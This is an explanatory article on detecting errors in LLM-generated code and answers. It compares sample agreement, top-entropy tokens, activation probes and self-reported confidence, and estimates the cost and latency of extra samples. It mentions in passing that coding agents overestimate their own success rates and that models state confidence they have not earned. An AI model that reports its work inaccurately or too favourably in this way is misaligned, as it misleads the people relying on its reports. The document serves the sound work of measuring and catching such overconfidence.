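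Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, including question answering, translation and summarising. One method used ten answers from a single model, and the other, a group comparison, used two from each of the five models, for the same total. On average, the group comparison had the higher AUROC on every task. The largest gains were 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and 0.14 on CoQA, whose questions are asked in conversation. Among the 5% of answers with the highest self-agreement, wrong answers differed more from the group's than right answers did, so the group comparison detects repeated errors.

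Stronger models gained too, though from a low starting point. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a score still not much better than chance.

The method worked best where the models tended to get the same questions right. Where each model could answer questions that the others couldn't, a right answer could look doubtful only because the others were wrong. Ensemble semantic entropy has the same weakness. If one model is always right and the other always wrong, the score is 0.69, the same as when each has its own bug. Pairing a strong model with a weak one will therefore make many of the strong model's best answers look doubtful.

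The gains were small on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. After each method rejected the 20% of answers it rated least certain, 73% of the remaining answers were correct with the group comparison and 75% with the model's own samples. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the small gains to questions with several valid answers. Shared errors could also explain them, since models trained on the same popular myths tend to repeat them.

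How different the models need to be is partly an open question. Hamidieh says in MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* that using models from different companies worked better than more complex approaches. But models from different companies can still share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Some of that agreement is chance, because two models picking wrong options at random on a four-option question would match a third of the time. More worryingly, larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

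Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Llama 3.1 70B made the same error in every sample on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a repeated error. The test was demanding because a single different answer from Llama broke the match, and the questions did not offer a fixed list of wrong options. Llama was also five times larger, so it could probably answer many of the questions correctly.

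The overlap in invented package names seems to vary a good deal between pairs of models. On average, two of Churilov's models shared 22% of the invented names that either produced, but DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini shared 34%. These figures pool names from thousands of prompts, so they don't show how often two models would invent the same name for the same prompt.

Looking up a package name in a registry is more reliable than asking another model, because the lookup doesn't depend on what any model learned. But a registered package is not necessarily safe. About 1% of the names invented by the models in Churilov's study appeared in a registry within six months, at least one of them with malware. The models also recommended at least 23 packages that the registries had already removed for containing malware.

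## Agreement compared with token probabilities, probes and self-reports

Agreement misses errors that recur in every sample. The three main alternatives are token probabilities, the model's activations, and the confidence the model states when asked. Gros and Devanbu tested all three against multisampling on the same programs.

| Signal | What it uses | Access needed | Labelled examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
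| Token probability | The probability of each token the model wrote | Token probabilities, which some companies withhold | A few, for Platt scaling |
| Multisampling | Differences between the main output and the comparison samples | Text only | A few, for Platt scaling |
| Self-report | The model's own estimate for each line | Text only, plus one more query | A few, for Platt scaling |
| Probe | Activations of the model that wrote the code, or of another model that reads it | The activations of at least one model | About a thousand programs, for training |

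### How the probe and the self-report work

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers, its activations, which reflect the token and the text before it. Gros and Devanbu took the activations $h_t$ of each token *t* from a model's middle layer. Their probe multiplies these by a matrix *W*, which reduces them to 32 numbers per token. To score a line, it takes the largest value of each of the 32 numbers among the line's tokens, a step called max pooling. A logistic function σ then turns the result into the probability that the line needs no edit:

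$$p_{\text{line}} = \sigma\Bigl(w \cdot \max_{t \in \text{line}} W h_t + b\Bigr)$$

Training adjusts *W*, *w* and *b* to reduce the squared error on labelled tokens, lines and whole programs. The language model itself doesn't change.

Max pooling lets one suspicious token decide a line's score. In the earlier eight-token line, `>=` should have been `>`. Suppose (the figures are invented) that one of the 32 numbers is 2.0 for `>=` and 0.1 for each of the other seven tokens. The maximum is 2.0, but the average is only 0.34. In practice, the pooling method had little effect on the probe's performance, and the choice of model that supplied the activations mattered more.

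GPT-4o's activations are private, so Gros and Devanbu fed its programs to the 0.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder and probed those models' activations. These probes measure how another model represents the code, so their success doesn't show that GPT-4o knew where its own mistakes were. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B also wrote some of the programs, and for those the 7B probe used the activations of the model that wrote them.

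For the self-report, Gros and Devanbu gave the model its own program with a list of the lines and asked for the probability that each line was correct and would stay unedited. The model could reason before answering, and GPT-4o used 432 tokens on average, about four times the length of a typical program in the study. About 4% of GPT-4o's replies had the wrong format, and for those they used the base rate. They gave every token the score of its line.

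### Results on the four benchmarks together

The table gives the results for GPT-4o's lines, with the programs from all four benchmarks in one pool.

| Method | Skill, raw | Skill, scaled | ECE, scaled | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | −0.34 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| Multisampling | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Self-report | −0.18 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| Probe, 0.5B model | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
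| Probe, 7B model | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.78 |

The probes did best. Before Platt scaling, they did better than predicting the base rate for every line, and the other methods did worse. The probes didn't necessarily need fewer labels, because training on about 1,100 labelled programs had already given them the right scale. The other methods need labels only for Platt scaling.

On Qwen's programs the probes had a much larger lead, with scaled skills of 0.31 and 0.33, compared with 0.13 for multisampling and 0.10 for self-report. Gros and Devanbu suggest that Qwen's mistakes were more frequent and perhaps more obvious. The probe that used Qwen's own activations beat the one on the 0.5-billion-parameter model by only 0.02. Tan and colleagues similarly found that a probe on a different, smaller model detected repeated errors almost as well as one on the model that made them.

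### The order reverses on RepoCod

The ranking changes when each benchmark is scored separately. The next table gives the scaled skill for GPT-4o's lines. For each benchmark, Gros and Devanbu trained the probes only on the other three, then fitted the two scaling parameters on that benchmark.

| Benchmark | Token probability | Multisampling | Self-report | Probe, 0.5B | Probe, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
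| HumanEval+ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MBPP+ | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| RepoCod | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

On RepoCod, the benchmark closest to ordinary work, multisampling scored much higher than the probes and the self-report. The order was the same for Qwen, with multisampling at 0.13, the probes at 0.01 to 0.04 and the self-report at 0.00.

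The probes did worse here mainly because they were trained on short exercises and contest puzzles but tested on functions from GitHub projects. In the pooled test, their training data came from every benchmark, including RepoCod. A team with enough labelled programs from its own repository to train a probe would be closer to the pooled test, though Gros and Devanbu did not test a probe trained and scored on RepoCod alone.

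A method can also score better on the pooled test by recognising which benchmark a program comes from. About 2% of GPT-4o's tokens need editing on HumanEval+, compared with 49% on RepoCod. Assigning every token its benchmark's base rate would give a pooled token skill of about 0.06 without detecting any errors. (This figure and the next two are calculated from the published token counts and skill scores.) A probe can learn to recognise the benchmarks because their programs look different, but multisampling has one scaling curve for all of them in the pooled test.

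With a separate curve for each benchmark, multisampling's pooled token skill would rise from 0.13 to about 0.18. The probes scored 0.14 and 0.17 in the pooled test, and the probes trained on other benchmarks would reach about 0.11 with separate curves. This suggests that the pooled table makes the probes' lead on tokens look larger than it is. It doesn't prove that multisampling is better, because probes trained on all four benchmarks might also gain from separate curves.

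The self-report, by contrast, gave excellent results on short functions and poor ones on RepoCod. On HumanEval+ it had an AUROC of 0.94 and a skill of 0.37 even before scaling, so it needed no labels there. However, only 24 of those programs were faulty, and GPT-4o may have seen solutions to such a well-known benchmark. On RepoCod, the raw self-reports had an ECE of 0.49, because GPT-4o was confident about many lines that needed edits. The prompt has no separate place for the project's other files, so the model may have had to judge calls to functions it could not see.

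The RepoCod labels that come from reference solutions may also favour multisampling. When a harmless line differs from the reference, a self-report that correctly approves it scores lower, while multisampling scores higher if the samples vary there. The reversal is good evidence that probes transfer poorly, but weaker evidence that multisampling finds real errors better than a self-report.

Some of what the probes learned carried over to prose. Gros and Devanbu tested the 0.5-billion-parameter model's probe, which was trained only on GPT-4o's code, on 1,200 answers from HaluBench, a collection of correct and hallucinated text. It had an AUROC of 0.72 but was overconfident, and its skill was only 0.07 even after rescaling.

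### Token probabilities at a program's weakest points

A single wrong token can break a program but barely change the average confidence over all its tokens. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), average token confidence on HumanEval+ was typically above 0.90 for both correct and incorrect programs, with a gap of about 0.01 between them. On BigCodeBench, CodeLlama was slightly more confident in its incorrect programs (0.956) than in its correct ones (0.943).

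*Code Is More Than Text* (2026) therefore computes the entropy of the model's distribution at each token and averages only the five highest values, which come from the tokens where the model is least certain. Suppose one program has 105 tokens with an entropy of 0.01 and five with an entropy of 0.9, while another has 110 tokens with an entropy of 0.05. Both have a mean entropy of about 0.05, but their top-five scores are 0.9 and 0.05.

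On Qwen3-14B, top-five entropy had an average AUROC of 0.728 over four benchmarks, the same as the best method that compared samples, and took less than a third of the computing time. On Devstral Small, a Mistral coding model, the two averaged 0.673 and 0.669. On DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, top-five entropy averaged only 0.588, and on HumanEval it was worse than chance, at 0.466. For that model, comparing samples had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.76 on contest problems, while top-five entropy had about 0.64.

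The comparison also leaves out the strongest ways of measuring agreement. The study's best sampling method compared the text of programs, and another used Sharma and David's symbolic execution. None grouped programs by running them on generated inputs, which worked much better for He and colleagues than asking a language model whether programs were equivalent. Top-five entropy has therefore performed as well as comparing the programs' text on some models, but nobody has shown that it performs as well as comparing their behaviour.

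These results are consistent with the poor performance of token probability in Gros and Devanbu's study. That study needed to identify which lines were wrong, whereas top-five entropy only has to predict whether the whole program fails. A hard task may make a model uncertain on one line and lead it into a mistake on another.

Entropy over comment tokens alone had an AUROC of 0.375, so code tended to be correct when the model was more uncertain about how to word its comments. Leaving comments out still lowered the overall score from 0.728 to 0.716.

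### Asking the model about its own answer

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied self-evaluation in models with up to 52 billion parameters. They showed a model a question with its own proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and measured P(True), the probability the model gave to "true". Most scores were close to 50% and poorly calibrated when the prompt had no worked examples, but calibration became reasonable with twenty. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) uses a version of this method as a baseline for code, in which the model answers with one word, Yes or No.

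The models judged their own answers better when they were shown other samples. In one example, the question is who the third president of the United States was, and the prompt lists five samples as brainstormed ideas: Thomas Jefferson twice, and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each. The model then has to judge whether James Monroe is right. Showing the samples helped substantially on tasks with short answers, but less on code and on mathematics problems with written solutions, possibly because five programs are harder to compare than five names.

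Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, the probability that they would answer correctly. They called this P(IK), for "I know". The training labels came from 30 sampled answers to each trivia question. On new trivia questions the AUROC was 0.864, but on writing Python functions it was 0.687. Adding Python functions and other tasks to the training raised the Python figure to 0.881. Three years later, Gros and Devanbu's probes also did worse on unfamiliar tasks.

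Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, have made self-reports more useful. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than calibrated token probabilities in four of seven tests on such models. Much of these models' doubt may arise during the reasoning, with little left by the time they write the final answer. The study also found that stated confidence was more closely related to whether a model would commit to its answer or abstain than to whether the answer was right.

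*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. More reasoning and larger size generally helped, but some newer models were worse than older ones. Two models had lower (better) Brier scores than the human tester, while several did worse than a calibrated random guesser.

A self-report can also rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a forecasting model's stated probabilities and a probe on its activations both had an AUROC of about 0.76, but the expected calibration error was 0.093 for the stated probabilities and 0.044 for the probe. Forecasts the model put at 93% came true 70% of the time, and those it put at 75% came true 44% of the time.

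Overconfidence remains a serious problem for code. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked coding agents to estimate their chance of success. Agents based on GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 35%, 22% and 27% of tasks respectively, and all three overestimated these rates. Their estimates were too high before and after the work, and even when the prompt told them to look for faults.

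Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, also found widespread overconfidence about security. Part of it may come from a mismatch between their question and their scoring. They asked models how likely the code was to be secure, assuming it passed its functional tests, but counted any program that failed those tests as insecure. Even a model that answered perfectly would look overconfident whenever its code failed the tests. This problem does not affect their finding that models judged functional correctness even less reliably.

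### Probes that predict agreement

Probes do not always outperform simpler signals, even on familiar tasks. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which a signal from hidden states was a better guide to whether programs were correct than token probabilities or stated confidence. But in *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), a probe on Qwen2.5-Coder had an AUROC of 0.677, compared with 0.703 for the probability of the whole program. For DiffuCoder, a model that refines a program in several passes instead of writing it from left to right, a probe scored 0.842 and token entropy scored 0.838.

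The other difficulty is that someone has to label which outputs are right. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, avoided this by training probes to predict semantic entropy, which is computed from repeated samples, instead of correctness. A trained probe estimates the entropy from the activations of a single output. These probes transferred to new tasks better than probes trained on correctness, but they were less accurate than sampling methods that used ten times as much compute.

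Like agreement, even a perfect probe of this kind would indicate certainty when the model repeats the same error. Tan and colleagues trained their probes on correctness, and only that kind of training gives a probe a signal for scoring such an answer differently.

Semantic entropy probes have been disappointing on small code models. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues, 2026) tested them on three models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters, using symbolic execution to group the training samples by behaviour. On HumanEval, the probes' predicted uncertainty correlated with correctness at −0.20, −0.48 and −0.42. Average token entropy correlated at −0.42, −0.23 and −0.22, so the probes were worse for the first model and better for the other two. The study doesn't report the correlation for semantic entropy itself, so the weak results could be because the probes predict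 it poorly or because agreement is a poor guide to whether these models' programs are correct.

Rakasi and colleagues then had each model rewrite a program whenever the probe indicated high uncertainty about it. The success rate fell for all three models on HumanEval and for two of them on BigCodeBench. The HumanEval test had only 31 problems, so each fall there was between one and three programs. Rewriting until the program passed its tests raised every success rate, but this was bound to happen because the same tests were used to decide when to stop and to score the result.

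A measure they call P(True) scored best in their comparison, with correlations of up to 0.84. It is the share of sampled programs that pass the tests, whereas the measure of the same name from Kadavath and colleagues involves asking the model. Calculating the share requires tests, and anyone who has tests can run them on the main output instead.

Other papers also use similar names for different measures. The "sampling-based consistency" of Siddiq and colleagues is also the share of samples that pass the tests. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.999 for self-consistency on Gemma 3 4B, but it appears to count correct samples rather than matching ones. None of these figures measures how well agreement works when the right answer is unknown. The Gemma study does fairly compare other signals for a small model. Stated confidence was nearly useless,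 with an AUROC of 0.554, because the model gave its highest rating 98% of the time. Token entropy reached 0.701 and a probe reached 0.805.

### Combining signals

Signals that make different mistakes can be worth more together than apart. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested this on three open reasoning models and 17 sets of questions. They took a majority vote over the samples and measured the share of samples that agreed with it. They also averaged the stated confidence of the samples that gave the winning answer. The combined score is simply

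$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{agreement} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{stated confidence}$$

The table gives the average AUROCs.

| Questions | Stated confidence, 1 sample | Stated confidence, 8 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Both, 2 samples | Both, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Science and engineering | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

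Combining agreement with stated confidence over two samples beat using either signal alone over eight. With two samples, agreement can only be 50% or 100%, so most questions tie, and stated confidence can break those ties. The exact weights made little difference as long as both signals were used.

With eight samples, agreement beat stated confidence on some sets (law, physics, engineering and the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition). None of the 17 sets involved writing programs. Del and colleagues' result is a good reason to try the method on code, though code would need a different measure of agreement, since two correct programs seldom have the same text.

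Vashurin and colleagues combine token probabilities with agreement by multiplying. Let $u_{\text{token}}$ be the main output's uncertainty according to its token probabilities, and let $g_i$ be its similarity to sample *i*, from 0 to 1. Then

$$u = u_{\text{token}} \times \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(1-g_i)$$

With perplexity as the token measure, the combined measure did better than perplexity alone in eight of nine pairings of model and task, covering question answering, translation and summarising. For Llama 3.1 8B on question answering, the score on the rejection scale rose from 0.532 to 0.571.

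Multiplying has a drawback when the model repeats an error. If every sample matches the main output, the second factor is zero, so the combined uncertainty is zero whatever the token probabilities are. An average still reflects the other signal. If all the samples agree on each of two answers, with stated confidences of 95% and 50%, Del and colleagues' formula gives scores of 0.975 and 0.75, so the more doubtful answer still ranks lower.

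Token uncertainty can also help select the activations a probe uses. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, pooled the activations of a response's most uncertain tokens and trained a classifier on them. It detected unreliable answers better than the uncertainty scores alone. The difference matters when the prompt contains a false statement. In their tests, misleading passages made models answer wrongly in most of 15 samples while token uncertainty stayed low.

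For code, *Code Is More Than Text* combines top-five entropy with two other signals. The first is how similar ten plans are when the model writes them in plain language. The second is the share of ten model-written tests that the program passes. The method ranks the programs by each signal, then orders them by a weighted average of those ranks. Its average AUROC across five models was 0.776, compared with 0.696 for the best baseline.

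The tests seem to contribute most to the combined score. In a trial with Qwen3-Coder-30B on MBPP, the full combination scored 0.748. Removing the tests lowered the score to 0.617, while removing the plans lowered it only to 0.739 and removing the entropy to 0.746. On Qwen3-14B, the tests alone averaged 0.763 and the full combination 0.800, a gain of 3.7 points. The paper reports a gain of 7.2 points over the best single signal, but that is the gain over top-five entropy. A model that misunderstands the task can write the same mistake into both its program and its tests, so the tests too may miss a repeated error.

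Another approach is to train one signal to imitate a better one. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trains reasoning models to state the confidence that a calibrated probe estimates from their activations. The trained model no longer needs the probe, so people who see only its text can benefit. Such training can improve the calibration of self-reports without fully correcting it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) averaged the stated confidence of samples that gave the same answer. Fine-tuning reduced the ECE from 0.18 to 0.10 on familiar kinds of question and from 0.31 to 0.18 on unfamiliar ones.

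### Choosing a signal

For short, self-contained functions, a self-report is the natural first choice because it needs only one more query and, on GPT-4o's programs, it beat multisampling on every benchmark except RepoCod. For code inside a larger project, multisampling has the best results so far among methods that need only text, though there are doubts about RepoCod's labels. A developer who can draw two samples could ask for a confidence with each and combine these with the agreement between the samples.

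A probe makes sense for a team that has about a thousand labelled programs of the kind it wants to check. Code review could supply these labels as a by-product, since a reviewer's corrections show which lines needed changing. The team should test the probe on a project that was not in the training data, because a random split of the same projects would not show whether the probe works poorly on new ones.

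Top-five entropy suits tools that have access to token probabilities but no time for more samples, such as autocomplete. The DeepSeek-Coder results show that the measure has to be tested on each model before use. If the main worry is errors that the model repeats across samples, more samples from the same model won't help, and neither will a probe trained to predict their agreement. A probe trained on correctness, or a comparison with a different model, is more likely to catch them.

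## What extra samples cost in compute, money and waiting time

Extra samples add to compute (the work the chips do), price (what the provider charges) and latency (how long the user waits), but by very different amounts. At current prices, generating a program and five comparison samples from a long prompt can cost about twice as much as generating the program alone, and take only slightly longer.

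### How a server shares the work

A server first processes the whole prompt. For each token, it computes a set of numbers, called keys and values, that it uses when processing later tokens. It then generates the output one token at a time. The prompt's keys and values are the same for every sample, so the server can compute them once and reuse them.

Take Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and suppose that the prompt holds 20,000 tokens of project code and each output has 500 tokens. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the prompt takes about 320 trillion operations and each output about 8 trillion. Six outputs with a shared prompt need 368 trillion operations, only 12% more than a single output. Without sharing they would need 1,968 trillion. (This leaves out the work of relating tokens to one another, which would change the figures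 somewhat but not the conclusion.)

Generating the outputs, by contrast, is slow because the chip has to read all the model's parameters, 16 gigabytes in this case, from memory for every new token. A chip that reads 3.2 terabytes a second and performs 800 trillion operations a second, roughly like Nvidia's H100, needs 5 milliseconds to read them but only 0.02 milliseconds to do one token's arithmetic. Servers therefore generate many outputs at once, which is called batching, so that each read of the parameters serves all of them. With these figures, the arithmetic takes longer than the reading only when a batch has more than 250 outputs, so five extra samples add hardly any time on an otherwise idle server.

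Memory usually runs out sooner. Llama 3 8B stores about 0.13 megabytes of keys and values per token, or 2.6 gigabytes for the 20,000-token prompt. A chip with 80 gigabytes has room for the model and about 24 such prompts. Six samples that share a prompt need only one copy of it, but each needs space for its own output.

A busy provider also fills its batches with other customers' requests, so an extra sample takes a place that someone else would have paid for. This is probably why providers discount a repeated prompt but charge the full rate for every output token.

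### The price of six outputs

Suppose the prompt has *P* tokens, and the model writes *K* outputs, including the main one, with an average of *T* tokens each. If an input token costs $c_{\text{in}}$ and an output token $c_{\text{out}}$, then *K* separate requests cost

$$C_{\text{separate}} = K\,(P\,c_{\text{in}} + T\,c_{\text{out}})$$

With prompt caching, the provider keeps the processed prompt for a while. The first request pays a slightly higher price, $c_{\text{write}}$, to store it, and the others pay a much lower one, $c_{\text{read}}$, to use it:

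$$C_{\text{cached}} = P\,c_{\text{write}} + (K-1)\,P\,c_{\text{read}} + K\,T\,c_{\text{out}}$$

The table applies both formulas to the prompt of 20,000 tokens and six outputs of 500 tokens. The Claude prices are from Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, as of November 2026. The others are OpenAI's from September 2026, before GPT-6.2. The first four price columns are per million tokens.

| Model | Input | Cache write | Cache read | Output | One output | Six, separate | Six, cached |
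|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $10 | $0.20 | $40 | $0.18 | $1.08 | $0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $5 | $0.20 | $20 | $0.09 | $0.54 | $0.18 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $12.50 | $1 | $50 | $0.225 | $1.35 | $0.50 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $2.50 | $0.20 | $10 | $0.045 | $0.27 | $0.10 |

With caching, six samples cost about twice as much as one. After the first, each sample from Fable 5.2 costs 2.4 cents, of which 2 cents is for the output.

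A tool gets these savings only if it sends the requests in the right order. Anthropic stores the prompt only once the first response begins, so a tool that sends all six requests together may find nothing in the cache. If the user were then charged for storing the prompt with each request, the total for Fable 5.2 would be $1.32, more than without caching. A tool can avoid this by requesting the main output, waiting for its first token, and then requesting the comparison samples. By default, those requests must start within five minutes of the first.

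Gros and Devanbu point out that some services return several outputs for one prompt and charge for the prompt only once. On those terms, six outputs at Fable 5.2's prices would cost $0.28.

Caching saves a smaller share of the total cost when the model reasons at length before answering, because providers generally bill reasoning as output. If each sample included 5,000 tokens of reasoning, one sample from Fable 5.2 would cost $0.38 and six would cost $1.54, about four times as much.

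Partway through a coding session, the prompt is often already cached. One output then costs 2.4 cents and six cost 14.4 cents, or six times as much. But the five extra samples add only 12 cents, compared with 16 cents in the table, so the cost of each extra sample is a better guide than the multiple.

Very short prompts don't qualify for caching, but they cost little to process again. An October 2025 version of Anthropic's *Prompt caching* set the minimum at 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, depending on the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists double the usual input and cache prices for prompts above 272,000 tokens, a length that a large repository can easily exceed.

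Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a half-price rate for requests that the company can process when it chooses, which suits work that nobody is waiting for. The discount can be combined with caching. Six cached outputs from Opus 5.5 would then cost 9 cents, the same as one ordinary output, if caching works equally well in a batch. A team could use this to check a day's generated code overnight.

### Parallel samples take as long as the slowest

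Suppose five samples take 4, 5, 5, 6 and 12 seconds. They take 32 seconds if run one after another and 12 seconds if run in parallel. The typical sample takes only 5 seconds, but the full score can't be computed until the slowest one finishes.

Drawing more samples makes a long wait more likely. If each sample has a 10% chance of being slow, at least one of five is slow 41% of the time, and at least one of ten 65% of the time. A tool could stop waiting after four of the five samples and have a score in 6 seconds. But the missing sample may be slow because the model took a different approach or had trouble with the task, so dropping it could hide the disagreement the tool is meant to detect.

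Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a fast mode that runs the model up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price. In that mode, the 12-second sample could take as little as 4.8 seconds, and the six cached outputs would cost $0.68.

In Gros and Devanbu's experiment, five comparison samples of a typical GPT-4o program totaled about 550 tokens, and an average self-report was 432 tokens. A self-report can't start until the main program is finished, so at an assumed speed of 100 tokens a second it would add 4.3 seconds. The five samples could all run in parallel with the main program and would take about 1.1 seconds each. A self-report therefore saves few tokens and takes longer when the program is short, but it would probably use far fewer tokens than five more versions of a program several hundred lines long.

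A probe on the model's own activations adds very little to the cost or the wait, since the model has already computed those activations. A probe on a second, smaller model also adds little, because that model can process all the program's tokens at once.

Gros and Devanbu suggest showing the program first and adding the confidence shortly afterwards. In the example above, if the main output arrived after 5 seconds, the highlights would appear 7 seconds later, while the developer was still reading. Programmers in the HiLDe study took 36 seconds to accept an ordinary assistant's suggestion, which would leave enough time for this. Someone using autocomplete may accept a line in a second or two, so top-five entropy suits autocomplete better.

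### How many samples are enough

Five comparison samples give token scores in steps of 0.2. Line scores are finer, with steps of 0.025 for an eight-token line. Some of that extra precision isn't real, though, because neighbouring tokens are often present or missing together.

A small number of samples can also miss a plausible alternative, just as a few test inputs can miss a difference between two programs. An alternative with probability $q$ is missing from all $n$ samples with probability $(1-q)^n$. When $q$ is 10%, the chance of missing the alternative is 59% with five samples and 12% with twenty, and it takes 29 samples to bring that chance below 5%. Fifty samples would still miss an alternative with a 2% probability 36% of the time.

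Valentin and colleagues use the same calculation to work out how much testing is needed to detect incoherence. Each trial draws two new programs and a new input. If the programs disagree at least 10% of the time, 29 trials will reveal a disagreement with 95% certainty. Estimating the rate of disagreement to within 10 percentage points with the same certainty takes 185 trials by their formula. Drawing two new programs for every trial would be expensive, so their experiments used a fixed pool of programs for each task and reused it for all the inputs.

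They also measured how the size of that pool affected the results for GPT-4o. For each benchmark, the table shows the total bill and, among tasks with some error, the share on which the programs disagreed.

| Programs per task | MBPP: bill | MBPP: detected | HumanEval: bill | HumanEval: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.76 | 40% | $0.89 | 33% |
| 5 | $4.40 | 64% | $2.22 | 58% |
| 10 | $8.81 | 72% | $4.45 | 70% |
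| 25 | $22.03 | 77% | $11.11 | 83% |
| 50 | $43.95 | 81% | $22.21 | 82% |

The second program is by far the best value. It costs about a fifth of a cent per MBPP task and reveals 40% of the tasks with errors. Going from two programs to ten costs about 22 cents for each additional percentage point on MBPP, and going from ten to fifty costs about $4. (The paper concludes that the bill grows faster than the number of programs, but its own figures show it growing almost exactly in proportion.)

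More samples helped much less in experiments by He and colleagues. They varied the number of programs from 5 to 20 on 50 LiveCodeBench problems. The AUROC of DSDE, their graded distance from the main output, stayed within 0.024 of its value with ten programs. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, three programs and three test inputs gave an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.844 for ten of each.

He and colleagues describe this as keeping about 93% of the AUROC. That figure overstates the benefit kept, because a score no better than chance would have an AUROC of 0.5, which is 59% of 0.844. Measured from 0.5, the smaller setup kept 82% of the benefit. This is still a good trade-off, since it needed less than a third of the programs and 9 program runs instead of 100.

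The two sets of results are compatible because Valentin and colleagues look for any disagreement on a task, so they find rarer mistakes as the pool grows. With a pool of fifty, more tasks also count as having an error, because one wrong program is enough. But He and colleagues tried to judge the main output, and a rare mistake in a comparison sample is little evidence about that output.

Three to five comparison samples are therefore a sensible start for a developer deciding whether to trust one program. More samples make sense for someone who wants to find unusual failures, or who needs a threshold so strict that it requires a finely graded score. Neither study tested how the number of samples affects the scores of individual lines, and Gros and Devanbu used five throughout.

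### Comparing the programs can cost more than writing them

Comparing the text of a few short programs takes a tiny fraction of a second, but comparing their behaviour requires running them. A study by He and colleagues timed four methods on LiveCodeBench, using GPT-4o mini to generate the programs and an Apple M4 Pro computer for the rest. The table gives each method's approximate average time per problem in seconds.

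| Method | Writing the programs | Further model calls | Making test inputs | Running the programs | Calculating the score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSDE, 10 inputs | 3 | – | under 0.005 | 2.7 | under 0.001 | 5.7 |
| HonestCoder | 3 | 7 | – | – | 1 | 11 |
| Semantic entropy, judged by a language model | 3 | 10 | – | – | under 0.001 | 13 |
| Incoherence, 1,000 inputs | 3 | – | 3 | 20 | 1 | 27 |

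Writing the programs took about half of the total time for DSDE and about a ninth for incoherence. With three programs and three inputs, DSDE's total time fell to about 2 seconds.

Incoherence was slow because it was run on 1,000 inputs. The algebra earlier showed that it is almost the same quantity as SDE, so it should take about as long as DSDE when both use ten inputs. In Valentin and colleagues' tests on MBPP, raising the number of inputs from 100 to 10,000 increased detection from 68% to 74%. This took more computing time but didn't add to the API bill. Going from five programs to ten increased detection by more.

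Generated programs may delete files or run forever, so a tool should run them in an isolated container. Anthropic gives each organisation 1,550 free hours of code execution a month and then charges $0.05 an hour. The minimum charge, for five minutes, is about 0.4 cents, which is less than one extra sample from Fable 5.2 cost in the earlier example.

Running time is a bigger problem in real projects. Gros and Devanbu selected RepoCod problems whose tests ran in about three minutes. Running such tests on a main output and five comparison samples would take about 18 minutes in sequence, or about three minutes on six machines. Comparing the text of the samples would give a result as soon as the last sample was ready. That is a strong reason to start with text comparison in large projects, even though it is cruder.

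### Stopping early

A tool can stop sampling once the remaining samples cannot change its decision. Suppose it accepts a program when at least four out of five comparison samples behave the same way as the program. It can then stop as soon as four samples match or two differ. This saves up to three samples on programs it rejects, but at most one on programs it accepts.

A bolder rule stops after two samples if both match the main output, and otherwise draws three more. If the first two match on 70% of tasks, the tool draws an average of

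$$0.7 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 5 = 2.9$$

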